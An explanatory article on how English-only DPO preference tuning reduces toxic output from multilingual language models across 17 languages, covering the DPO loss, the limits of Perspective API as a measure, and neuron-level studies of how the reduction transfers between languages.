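# Reducing toxic output in many languages by preference tuning in English only

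## The training method and its English data

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, showed that training a multilingual language model on English examples alone reduces its toxic output in many languages. They used direct preference optimization (DPO). In one model, the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages.

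### Toxic continuations

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) given the text so far, and it generates text by picking one token after another. A base model, trained only on this prediction task, tends to continue a text in the same vein. One test prompt in the Brown study is a death threat against gay people that breaks off mid-sentence. mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, continued the threat when prompted in English and generated a threat to kill the victims' families when prompted in Chinese.

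After the English training, mGPT continued the Spanish version of the prompt with something like a news report in which a president confirms the deaths of some young people. The Chinese continuation still included a promise to judge the victims, but added that they had done nothing wrong. The aim is therefore modest. The trained model still continues the prompt instead of refusing or objecting to it, but the continuation is less toxic.

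Toxicity here covers insults, threats, slurs, sexually explicit text and other abuse. Most researchers have measured it with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that gives a text a score between 0 and 1. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Later tests followed the method of *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which cut 100,000 sentences from English web pages in half, gave the first halves to several models and scored 25 continuations of each. GPT-2, an English model from OpenAI, produced at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the harmless ones.

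The classifier is imprecise. When Gehman and colleagues read 100 of GPT-2's texts, they agreed with it on 80. They also cite evidence that such classifiers overrate the toxicity of texts that merely mention a minority or use African American English. The classifier is still widely used, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counted 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. The service ends on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to rerun these measurements with the original classifier.

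### The cost of working language by language

Detoxification means changing a model so that its continuations are less toxic. Gehman and colleagues tried several methods on GPT-2. Blocking a list of swearwords hardly helped, and 81% of toxic prompts still led to a toxic continuation. Further training on non-toxic web documents reduced this to 59%. A steering method called PPLM reduced it to 49%, but took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2. They therefore ran PPLM only 10 times per prompt instead of 25, which makes its result look better than it would have with 25 tries. Each method relied on English material, whether a word list, a sorted collection of documents or a trained toxicity classifier.

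Extending such methods to other languages meant finding the same kind of material in each language. *From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) did this for nine languages, with mGPT as the base model. Both of its methods compare two additional next-token predictions, one derived from toxic comments and one from non-toxic comments. They then raise the base model's probability for tokens that are more likely in the non-toxic prediction than in the toxic one, and lower it for those that are less likely. DExperts gets the two predictions from finetuned models, while Goodtriever gets them by searching two stores of comments.

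Because they lacked enough labeled comments in every language, Pozzobon and colleagues machine-translated 3,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic English comments into the other eight. In a separate check on 1,000 toxic English comments, Perspective's toxicity scores dropped after translation into every language except Portuguese. The translated data still worked better than comments originally written in the target languages. DExperts cut toxicity by 32% with translated data and 28% with native data, and Goodtriever cut it by 44% and 38%, measured by the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. The team thinks the most likely reason is that Perspective's own training data included a lot of text translated from English, in which case part of the advantage comes from how toxicity was scored.

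Translated training data worked poorly for the related task of rewriting a rude sentence politely while keeping its content, which is narrower than continuing a text. In *MultiParaDetox*, Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko (2024) trained a model on translated English pairs, and a classifier rated 45% of its Russian rewrites non-toxic, compared with 77% for a model trained on pairs written by Russian speakers. Russian and Ukrainian have many insults with no English counterpart, so data translated from English will not include them.

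Dementieva and colleagues paid crowd workers only $880 for the native Russian pairs, $849 for the Ukrainian and $278 for the Spanish. It was harder to find toxic text in each language, native speakers to correct the instructions, and a crowdsourcing platform that covered the language. In Spanish, they obtained usable rewrites for just 337 toxic sentences. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) later added German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Amharic, with an annotation process for each. Training in English alone would make all of this unnecessary, if the effect carried over to other languages.

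### The DPO loss

DPO comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who wanted a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older procedure people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then tunes the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from its starting point. DPO needs only the pairs and one loss function:

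$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred continuation and $y_l$ the rejected one. For detoxification, $y_w$ is non-toxic and $y_l$ is toxic. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training. Each $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of a whole continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ uses the natural logarithm and is positive if training has made $y$ more probable and negative if less probable. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes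 the average over all pairs in the dataset.

The ratios come from the older objective, which maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for distance from the reference model (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). For any reward function $r$, the best policy under that objective multiplies the reference model's probability of each continuation by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides the results by their total, $Z(x)$, so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $\rho$ now compares this best policy with the reference model. $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible continuation. But Rafailov and colleagues assume the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that one continuation beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both continuations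 of a prompt, so it cancels, leaving the expression inside the loss, where the model's own log-ratios replace the reward model.

For a single pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at $-\log \sigma(0) = \ln 2 = 0.693$, because the policy is identical to the reference model and both log-ratios are 0. If training raises the log-ratio of the preferred continuation to +2 and lowers that of the rejected one to −8, the preferred text becomes about 7 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected text about 3,000 times less probable. The scaled margin is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-8)) = 1$, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(1) = 0.313$.

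The loss depends only on that margin. Log-ratios of −3 and −13 would also give 0.313, although the preferred continuation would then be 20 times less probable than before training. The gradient for each pair pushes the probability of the preferred text up and that of the rejected text down, but the two share the same weights, and the loss still decreases if both probabilities fall, as long as the toxic text's falls by a larger factor. Supervised finetuning instead raises the probability of the texts it is given to imitate and uses no rejected examples.

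The constant $\beta$ sets how far the policy must move from the reference model to lower the loss by a given amount. Reducing a pair's loss to 0.313 takes a gap of 1 between the log-ratios when $\beta = 1$, but a gap of 10 when $\beta = 0.1$. A pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the scaled margin, so the pair has less influence as the model gets it right. The weight falls from 0.5 at $m = 0$ to 0.27 at $m = 1$. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text could degenerate.

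### How the English pairs were made

Li and colleagues took all their preference data, 24,576 English pairs, from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024). Lee, Bai and colleagues had built the set to study what DPO does inside GPT-2, where it leaves the neurons that promote toxic words in place but keeps them from firing.

The prompts are sentences from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Lee and colleagues generated the preferred continuations with the medium-sized GPT-2, using greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. They generated the rejected continuations with the same model, using PPLM to steer it towards toxicity.

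*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method for controlling a language model without changing its weights. A small classifier estimates from the model's internal activations whether the text has some attribute. Before each new token, PPLM uses the classifier's gradient to shift the stored activations for earlier tokens in the direction that makes the attribute more likely, usually over several small steps. The model then predicts the next token from the shifted activations. Dathathri and colleagues themselves used PPLM to make text less toxic, by shifting the activations in the opposite direction.

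Lee and colleagues supplied the toxicity classifier. It is a linear probe, in effect one list of weights applied to GPT-2's last-layer activations after they are averaged over the text. They trained it on a public dataset of 561,808 comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

DPO on these pairs lowered GPT-2's average toxicity score on 1,199 especially provocative English prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. Li and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 for their multilingual models.

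No person wrote the continuations or chose between them, and the preference label depends on how each text was generated. This makes the dataset cheap to produce, but the two texts in a pair differ in more than toxicity. One is GPT-2's most probable text, and the other is text that PPLM has steered away from it. Dathathri and colleagues warn that steering soon produces unnatural text unless it is kept close to the original model, and they included two restraints for this purpose. Lee and colleagues kept both, but set one at the loose end of the range that Dathathri and colleagues recommend. A model trained on these pairs may therefore learn partly from odd phrasing as well as from toxicity.

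The pairs are also in one language and about toxicity alone, as Li and colleagues intended. A benchmark study from the same year had already found lower toxicity in many languages among preference-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2, but those versions had learned from large, mixed collections of preferences, so it was impossible to tell which part of the data had reduced toxicity. With Lee's pairs, a drop in Korean toxicity cannot come from Korean preference examples or from general training in helpfulness. Any drop must also generalize across other differences. The training prompts are encyclopedia sentences, while the test prompts are hostile, and the continuations came from GPT-2, although Rafailov and colleagues advise using pairs that resemble the output of the model being trained.

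### Why transfer was in doubt

As of 2024, earlier work had found mixed results on whether training in one language carries over to others. Pozzobon and colleagues had found that adding data in one language could lower toxicity in others, especially with the finetuned DExperts. Li and colleagues, surveying earlier work, report that reward models trained on English preferences had helped with summarization in other languages, but preference tuning on mostly English data had made models worse at answering questions in other languages. Supervised finetuning for polite rewriting had carried over only weakly.

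Earlier results from safety training gave the least reason to expect that English-only tuning would work in other languages. Teaching models in English to refuse harmful requests had carried over poorly to other languages. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that even training on translated examples helped much less in languages such as Hausa and Igbo than in Spanish or French.

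## What the training changed in 17 languages

Li and colleagues ran the English training on six models to see whether detoxification would transfer to other languages better than refusal training had. They gave each model toxic prompts in 17 languages before and after the training. The average toxicity score of the continuations fell by more than half in all six models. The larger models kept more of their toxicity, and every model's text became less predictable.

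### Models and training

The two smallest models were mGPT and the 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration. Li and colleagues finetuned all the weights in both. The other four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters: a larger BLOOM, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Aya-23, a multilingual model from Cohere. Both Llama models were trained mostly on English text.

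For these four models, the team used QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the model's weights and keeping them fixed. Training changes only small matrices added to each layer, which here made up less than 2% of the parameters. Training took less than 12 hours for the small models and only about 24 for Aya-23 and the Llamas.

### Prompts and toxicity measures

The test prompts came from RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts per language that tend to draw out toxic text. Its makers had professionals translate prompts from the English RealToxicityPrompts and wrote others by hand to provoke toxicity specific to one culture. About 40% of the prompts contain toxic words. Li and colleagues did not analyze culture-specific toxicity separately, so it is unclear whether training on English pairs reduces it as much as other toxicity.

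Each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens for every prompt, roughly 425,000 before training and as many after. It chose each token from only the most probable ones that together held 80% of the probability. If training pushes a toxic word out of this group, the word cannot appear, so a modest shift in probabilities can produce a large drop in measured toxicity.

Perspective API scored each continuation, and the team summarized the scores in three ways:

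- Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the score of the worst of a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.
- Average toxicity is the mean score of all continuations.

A model's toxicity probability can be high even when most of its text is harmless, because a prompt counts if any of its 25 continuations is toxic. If each continuation independently had a 2.5% chance of being toxic, all 25 would be harmless with probability $0.975^{25} = 0.53$, and about 47% of prompts would yield at least one toxic continuation, which is mGPT's level before training. Its level after training, 3.9%, corresponds to a chance of about 0.16% per continuation. The true shares of toxic continuations must be somewhat higher than 2.5% and 0.16%, because some prompts are more provocative than others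 and toxic continuations are concentrated on those.

### The drop in toxicity

| Model | Training | Toxicity probability before | Toxicity probability after | EMT before | EMT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | Full | 46.8% | 3.9% | 0.502 | 0.157 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | Full | 45.6% | 6.3% | 0.493 | 0.185 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | QLoRA | 49.2% | 14.5% | 0.517 | 0.269 |
| Llama 2 7B | QLoRA | 55.5% | 21.4% | 0.557 | 0.314 |
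| Llama 3 8B | QLoRA | 64.2% | 20.1% | 0.613 | 0.298 |
| Aya-23 8B | QLoRA | 56.8% | 23.2% | 0.559 | 0.303 |

These are averages over the 17 languages. For mGPT, Li and colleagues also averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. (The running text of the published paper misprints mGPT's change in EMT as 0.157 to 0.301.)

The paper's charts show four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish), four Romance ones (Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese) and three Slavic ones (Russian, Polish and Czech), along with Hindi, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. The averages cover all 17, but only 16 test transfer, because the training data was in English. Including English makes little difference to the result. Even if every English prompt had drawn a toxic continuation from mGPT before training and none had afterwards, the average for the other 16 languages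 would still have fallen from 43.5% to 4.1%.

The choice of measure matters more. mGPT's toxicity probability fell by 92% but its EMT by 69%, because toxicity probability depends on a cutoff. A prompt whose worst continuation drops from 0.55 to 0.45 no longer counts as toxic, although the text may have barely improved. EMT has no cutoff, and it still fell substantially. After training, the worst of mGPT's 25 continuations for each prompt scored 0.157 on average, not far above the 0.121 its average continuation scored before training.

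### Why the larger models improved less

After training, the four larger models still produced a toxic continuation for 14.5% to 23.2% of prompts. Li and colleagues think this is probably because QLoRA trains so few parameters. To check, they trained BLOOM 1.7B with QLoRA and with full finetuning, using the same settings and number of steps, and the QLoRA version remained more toxic.

So QLoRA weakens the effect in a small model, at least with those settings. The learning rate was the one used for full finetuning, and a higher rate might have narrowed the gap. The check also doesn't show that a fully finetuned 7B model would do as well as mGPT. In the main experiment, the team fully finetuned every small model and used QLoRA for every large one, so their results cannot separate the effect of size from that of the training method. The obvious test would have been to fully finetune BLOOM 7.1B.

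Larger models may also have more toxicity to remove. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark study, found that toxicity rises with size within a family of base models. The two BLOOMs fit this pattern, but the larger one started only 3.6 percentage points higher and ended 8.2 points higher, so its starting level cannot fully explain the result. Llama 3 had the highest starting level, and its toxicity fell by 44.1 points, slightly more than mGPT's 42.9. Its result looks weak only when measured by the percentage reduction or by the toxicity that remained.

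### Fluency, variety and knowledge

Li and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, using a separate multilingual model, mT5-XL, to score each continuation given its prompt. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the scoring model assigns to the tokens. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which researchers usually treat as more fluent. Training raised mGPT's perplexity from 18.74 to 23.68, so the average probability per token fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. Perplexity rose in all six models, by 13% (BLOOM 7.1B) to 37% (BLOOM 1.7B). The team notes that other finetuning methods for detoxification have raised perplexity to a similar degree.

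After a toxic prompt, a harmless continuation is less predictable than a toxic one, however well written it is, so part of the rise in perplexity is probably not a loss of fluency. Li and colleagues give this explanation, which is plausible, but they measured perplexity only after RTP-LX prompts. Measuring it after harmless prompts as well would have shown how much of the increase remains when there is no toxicity to avoid.

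Their figures are also medians, because a few broken continuations with extreme perplexity, which even the untrained models produced, would otherwise dominate the average. The median is reasonable for describing typical text, but it would hardly move if training turned a few more continuations in a hundred into gibberish. For mGPT, the team also plotted the full distribution in each language. The distributions before and after training largely overlap, mostly between 10 and 30, although the upper range rose along with the median.

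The loss of fluency depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Li and colleagues trained mGPT at five rates between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$. From the lowest rate to the highest, EMT after training fell from about 0.35 to 0.16, while perplexity rose from about 21 to nearly 24. Measured from the untrained model, the drop in toxicity and the rise in perplexity at the lowest rate were both somewhat under half of those at the highest, so lowering the rate did not improve the trade-off. The mGPT results in the table come from the highest rate.

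Earlier work on English had found that preference training makes a model's outputs more alike, so a loss of diversity was also expected here. Diversity was measured as the share of distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) or token sequences in the continuations of a prompt. Aya-23 lost the most, with its share of distinct two-token sequences falling from 0.781 to 0.660. Both Llamas lost some diversity, mGPT lost a little, and the two BLOOMs gained slightly.

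A loss of variety could also make the toxicity results look better than they are. A model that writes 25 similar continuations has fewer real chances to produce a toxic one, which lowers both EMT and toxicity probability. Similarity does not lower average toxicity in this way, and average toxicity fell from 0.150 to 0.062 in Aya-23 and from 0.121 to 0.028 in mGPT, so repetition cannot account for most of the improvement.

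The team checked general ability on only one model, BLOOM 7.1B, citing limited computing power. They used translations of three multiple-choice tests: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (picking the most plausible ending to a passage) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). The languages were Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese, though Vietnamese is not among the 17 in the toxicity test. Ten of the 12 scores rose and two fell, none by more than 0.7 points.

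That is only partly reassuring, because BLOOM 7.1B was an easy case. Its MMLU scores were between 27% and 29% before training, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so MMLU could hardly have shown a loss. BLOOM 7.1B also had the smallest rise in perplexity of the six models. The two fully finetuned models had the largest rises, but the team did not run these tests on them.

### Perspective API as a measuring instrument

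All the toxicity figures depend on one classifier, Perspective, so Li and colleagues tested only the 17 RTP-LX languages it supports. All 17 have medium or large amounts of text available for training. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* reports higher toxicity in languages with less text, so the experiment leaves out the languages where the problem may be worst.

Perspective scores a text in isolation, so a continuation can score as harmless even if it goes along with a toxic prompt. After the death threat against gay people, the trained mGPT continued in English with "we're going to come together and say what we want". This is innocuous on its own, but it is less clearly a turn away from violence when read after the threat.

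A given score also does not mean the same thing in every language. *Aya Model* (2024) describes a test in which researchers translated a set of non-toxic English prompts into 13 other languages, and Perspective consistently rated some languages' versions as more toxic than others. *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that Perspective wrongly rates German text as more toxic. Perspective can also underrate toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Comparing scores within one language before and after training removes some of this bias, since the same classifier scores both sets of texts. It does not help with insults the classifier fails to recognize, because those are missing from both scores.

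Jigsaw also released the comments used to train the toxicity probe that Lee and colleagues used to generate the rejected texts, so the training data and the final scores rest on related ideas of what counts as toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* warns that in such cases a model can score well by reproducing the classifier's mistakes. Human ratings of a sample of continuations would have been an independent check.

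Jigsaw also retrained the classifier over time without giving it version numbers. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts data in February 2023, less than three years after its original scoring. The number of prompts rated toxic dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place. For one recently published detoxification method, rescoring the same texts was alone enough to lower EMT by 29%, from 0.332 to 0.236. This is about as large as the reduction DExperts achieved in mGPT with native-language data.

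This is mainly a problem when comparing papers. If Li and colleagues scored their texts from before and after training at about the same time, updates to the classifier would not explain the difference. But their 69% cut in mGPT's EMT does not prove that English DPO works better than Goodtriever, which cut it by 44% with translated data, because the two experiments used different prompts and may have used different versions of the classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the generated texts with the date of scoring, and rescoring old texts before comparing them with new ones.

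Rescoring will be possible only until the service closes, and Jigsaw is not directly helping users move to another tool. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, the closure makes the existing problem permanent for published results and makes benchmarks that depend on Perspective irreproducible. The paper urges researchers to archive their scores before then, with the query date and threshold, and to use the archives only for historical comparison. For new evaluations, it recommends human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with openly available weights.

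Its own archive holds scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts and PolygloToxicityPrompts but not RTP-LX, and the stored scores cannot be used to rate newly generated text. Anyone who repeats the experiment in 2027 can still test whether English training lowers toxicity in other languages, but cannot check the exact figures.

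## How English training reaches other languages inside the model

Training on English text can change a model's Korean output because the model uses the same weights for both languages, but this doesn't explain why the Korean becomes less toxic. Building on Lee and colleagues' findings in GPT-2, Li and colleagues identified 36 neurons in mGPT that fire on toxic prompts in many languages and become less active after DPO. They concluded that suppressing these neurons explains the transfer. Later experiments on other models suggest that a few toxic neurons account for only a small part of DPO's effect.

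### The residual stream and MLP neurons

A language model of this type keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which has 1,024 numbers in the medium-sized GPT-2. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, first through attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and then through a feed-forward network, the MLP. After the last layer, the model compares the result with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and gives a higher probability to tokens that match better.

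Leaving out bias terms and normalization, the MLP's contribution is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = g(k_j \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream as the MLP receives it. Neuron $j$ has a key vector $k_j$, which detects a pattern, and a value vector $v_j$, which the neuron adds to the stream. The dot product $k_j \cdot x$ is large when the pattern is present. The nonlinearity $g$ turns this product into the activation $a_j$, which scales $v_j$. GPT-2 and mGPT use the GELU function, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative inputs into negative numbers close to zero.

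The value vectors stay fixed when the model runs, so researchers can find which tokens each one promotes by taking its dot product with every token's stored vector. If that product is 1 for some token and the neuron's activation is 2, the neuron raises the token's score by 2. If we ignore later layers, this multiplies the token's probability relative to an unaffected token by $e^2$, or about 7.

### What DPO changed in GPT-2

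Lee and colleagues' toxicity probe is a vector with as many dimensions as the residual stream, so they could use it to search for toxic neurons. They took the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to it in direction and found that the top vectors promote swearwords, insults or sexual terms. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's residual stream lowered GPT-2's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, about 60% of the reduction that DPO achieved.

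DPO barely changed the toxic value vectors. Throughout the model, the weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. But the toxic neurons' activations fell because many tiny weight changes in earlier layers together shifted their input, the residual stream, and reduced its dot product with their key vectors.

Much of this shift came from nearly inactive neurons. Their activations were slightly negative, so a small change to a neuron's value vector entered the residual stream with its sign reversed. Each neuron contributed very little, but there were thousands of them. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 kept its other abilities because the shift was spread across so many neurons.

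The toxic neurons still worked after DPO training. Multiplying the key vectors of seven of them by ten raised the trained model's toxicity from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before training, without changing its perplexity on Wikipedia text. This shows that a few neurons can bring the toxicity back, but not that DPO had removed it mainly by keeping those neurons from firing.

### The 36 neurons in mGPT

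Li and colleagues applied the same approach to mGPT, which has 24 layers of 8,192 neurons, or 196,608 in all. They trained a toxicity probe on English comments. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, a modest result given that about 90% of the comments were non-toxic. They then took the 100 value vectors closest to the probe and ran mGPT on English prompts from RTP-LX. Of the 100 corresponding neurons, 36 had a positive average activation over the next 20 tokens, and the team called these the actual sources of toxicity.

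Some of the 36 value vectors each promote words on one theme in several languages. One promotes words about propaganda, fraud and corruption, including Russian and German ones. Another promotes words for catastrophe, failure and violation in English, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. Five are mainly about sexual content.

The rest of the list is less convincing, so "toxic neurons" is a loose name for the group. The team could not find a toxic theme for 16 of the 36 neurons and marked them "N/A". Several of these promote word endings or strings of capital letters. Among the themes the team did assign, "exclamations" and "legislation terms" are not toxic either. The "N/A" neurons are mostly further from the probe, with 5 among the 17 closest and 11 among the other 19.

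Li and colleagues then measured the 36 activations while mGPT continued toxic prompts in all 17 languages. Before DPO, the average activation was positive in many of the languages, even though they had selected the neurons using only English. After DPO, it was lower in every language. They use the term "dual multilinguality" for the combined finding that the value vectors promote related words in several languages and the key vectors respond to toxic prompts in several languages.

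An invented example shows how one shift could work in two languages. Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers, and the third encodes the language. A toxic neuron has the key vector $(2, -1, 0)$, so the third number doesn't affect its activation. English training adds the same shift, $(-1.2, 0.3, 0)$, to the stream for an English threat and for its Spanish translation.

| Prompt | Input before | Dot product before | Activation before | Input after | Dot product after | Activation after |
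|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 2.48 | (0.3, 0.8, 1) | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| Spanish | (1.2, 0.4, −1) | 2.0 | 1.95 | (0, 0.7, −1) | −0.7 | −0.17 |

If the value vector adds 1 to an insult's score in either language for each unit of activation, the neuron initially makes the English insult about 12 times as probable and the Spanish one about 7 times as probable. After the shift, it makes both slightly less probable. This required no Spanish training because the two inputs already had similar values in the components that the key vector weights.

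The example also assumes that the Spanish prompt gets the same shift, but the earlier layers that produce the shift could produce a different one for Spanish. Li and colleagues did not compare the shifts directly. They found lower activations in 17 languages, which a shared shift would cause, but they measured these activations while the model was writing. The model writes less toxic text after DPO, so neurons that respond to toxic text would fire less even if something else had made the text milder. Measuring the activations on identical texts before and after training would have ruled out this explanation.

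### Turning the neurons up and down

To test whether the neurons cause toxic text, Li and colleagues changed their activations in the version of mGPT that had not been preference-tuned. They added 5 to the activations of four neurons linked to sexual content and prompted the model with "I want to" in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. Harmless continuations, such as wanting to be a doctor, became sexually explicit in all four languages. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

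That is a reduction of 82%, close to the 77% that DPO achieved in the same model's average toxicity, although the team generated the text differently in the two experiments. The intervention shows that the 36 neurons can control toxicity in many languages. It doesn't show that DPO works by lowering these neurons, because the experimenters chose how far to lower them, and DPO may have lowered them much less.

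Li and colleagues also don't report how fluent the edited model's text is, or what happens after lowering 36 randomly chosen neurons by the same amount. A large enough disturbance could make a model write gibberish, which a toxicity classifier may well score as harmless.

### Patching in DPO's actual changes

A better test, called activation patching, is to give the toxic neurons the activations they have after DPO, leave the rest of the model untrained, and see how much of the improvement appears. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on GPT-2 Medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B.

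They used the same English training pairs and test prompts as Lee and colleagues. For each model, they took the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe. They set each of these neurons in the original model to its average activation after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Doing the same with only the neurons that clearly promote toxic tokens, between 3 and 59 per model, reproduced 20% in GPT-2 and under 2% in the others.

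To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron's output pointed in the probe's direction before and after DPO. In every model, between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons contributed less to that direction after DPO, and the others contributed more. Toxicity fell because the reductions outweighed the increases.

The neurons that helped reduce toxicity fall into four groups, based on whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Toxicity falls when activations decrease in neurons whose value vectors point towards it, even if those activations were already negative, and when activations increase in neurons whose value vectors point away from it. If a neuron of the second kind has a negative activation, it adds the reverse of its value vector, which for some neurons promotes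 swearwords. Raising the activation towards zero reduces that contribution.

In GPT-2, patching these groups one after another gave the following results:

| Neurons set to their post-DPO activations | Toxicity | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0% |
| The 256 closest to the probe | 0.465 | 24% |
| Towards toxicity, positive activation | 0.407 | 41% |
| Also: away from toxicity, negative activation | 0.216 | 98% |
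| Also: towards toxicity, negative activation | 0.194 | 105% |
| Also: away from toxicity, positive activation | 0.139 | 121% |
| Full DPO, for comparison | 0.210 | 100% |

The toxicity scores come from Detoxify, a different classifier from the one Lee and colleagues used, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. In the other three models, the four groups together reproduced 85% to 117% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

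It isn't surprising that the four groups reproduce the effect, since in GPT-2 they contain 57,501 neurons, 58% of the total, and include only neurons whose change helped reduce toxicity. Full DPO also includes the changes that worked against the reduction, which is probably why patching the groups can reduce toxicity more than full DPO does. The small share of the effect that comes from the 256 most toxic neurons is stronger evidence against the simpler explanation.

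*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* overturns only part of the earlier account of GPT-2. Lee and colleagues had already found that DPO's weight changes were small and spread across the model. They thought these changes reduced toxicity by steering the residual stream away from a few toxic neurons. The patching results suggest that most of the effect bypasses those neurons, and that the many small changes also lower toxicity more directly.

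Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared DPO with their own method in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. In a sample text, DPO's changes to the residual stream were small and spread over many tokens and layers. Across their toxic examples, however, activations changed most in neurons whose value vectors pointed most strongly towards or away from toxicity. The most toxic neurons may thus change more than others but still contribute little in total because there are so few.

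### How far the challenge applies to mGPT

Yang and colleagues used only English prompts and did not test mGPT. The share of DPO's effect that toxic neurons explained varied tenfold across their four models. It was highest in GPT-2, which is the closest of the four to mGPT in design because the other three have a different kind of MLP. If mGPT behaves like GPT-2, toxic neurons might explain a quarter of DPO's effect, but that is a guess.

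The two teams also selected neurons differently. Li and colleagues kept only neurons that were active on toxic prompts, whereas Yang and colleagues took the 256 closest to the probe, regardless of activity. In GPT-2, most of the 100 closest had slightly negative activations both before and after DPO, so Li and colleagues' criterion would have excluded many of them. A smaller set of active neurons could account for more of the drop in toxicity per neuron, but the set would have to account for far more of it to be the main cause.

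Yang and colleagues' four groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, roughly for swearing, milder insults and sexual terms, about 75% of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one and away from it on another, so the groups no longer made sense. This doesn't affect the patching result for the 256 neurons, though a different definition of toxicity might have selected different neurons.

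No one appears to have published an experiment that sets mGPT's 36 neurons to their actual post-DPO activations and measures toxicity in each of the 17 languages. Until someone does, the claim that suppressing these neurons explains the transfer is weak. There is stronger evidence that mGPT represents some toxic content similarly across languages, and the transfer needs this similarity whether DPO works through these neurons or through small changes to most of the network. In the second case, those changes must still reduce toxicity when the input is Korean, which is more likely if the model represents toxic Korean and toxic English similarly.

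### Shared features in newer models

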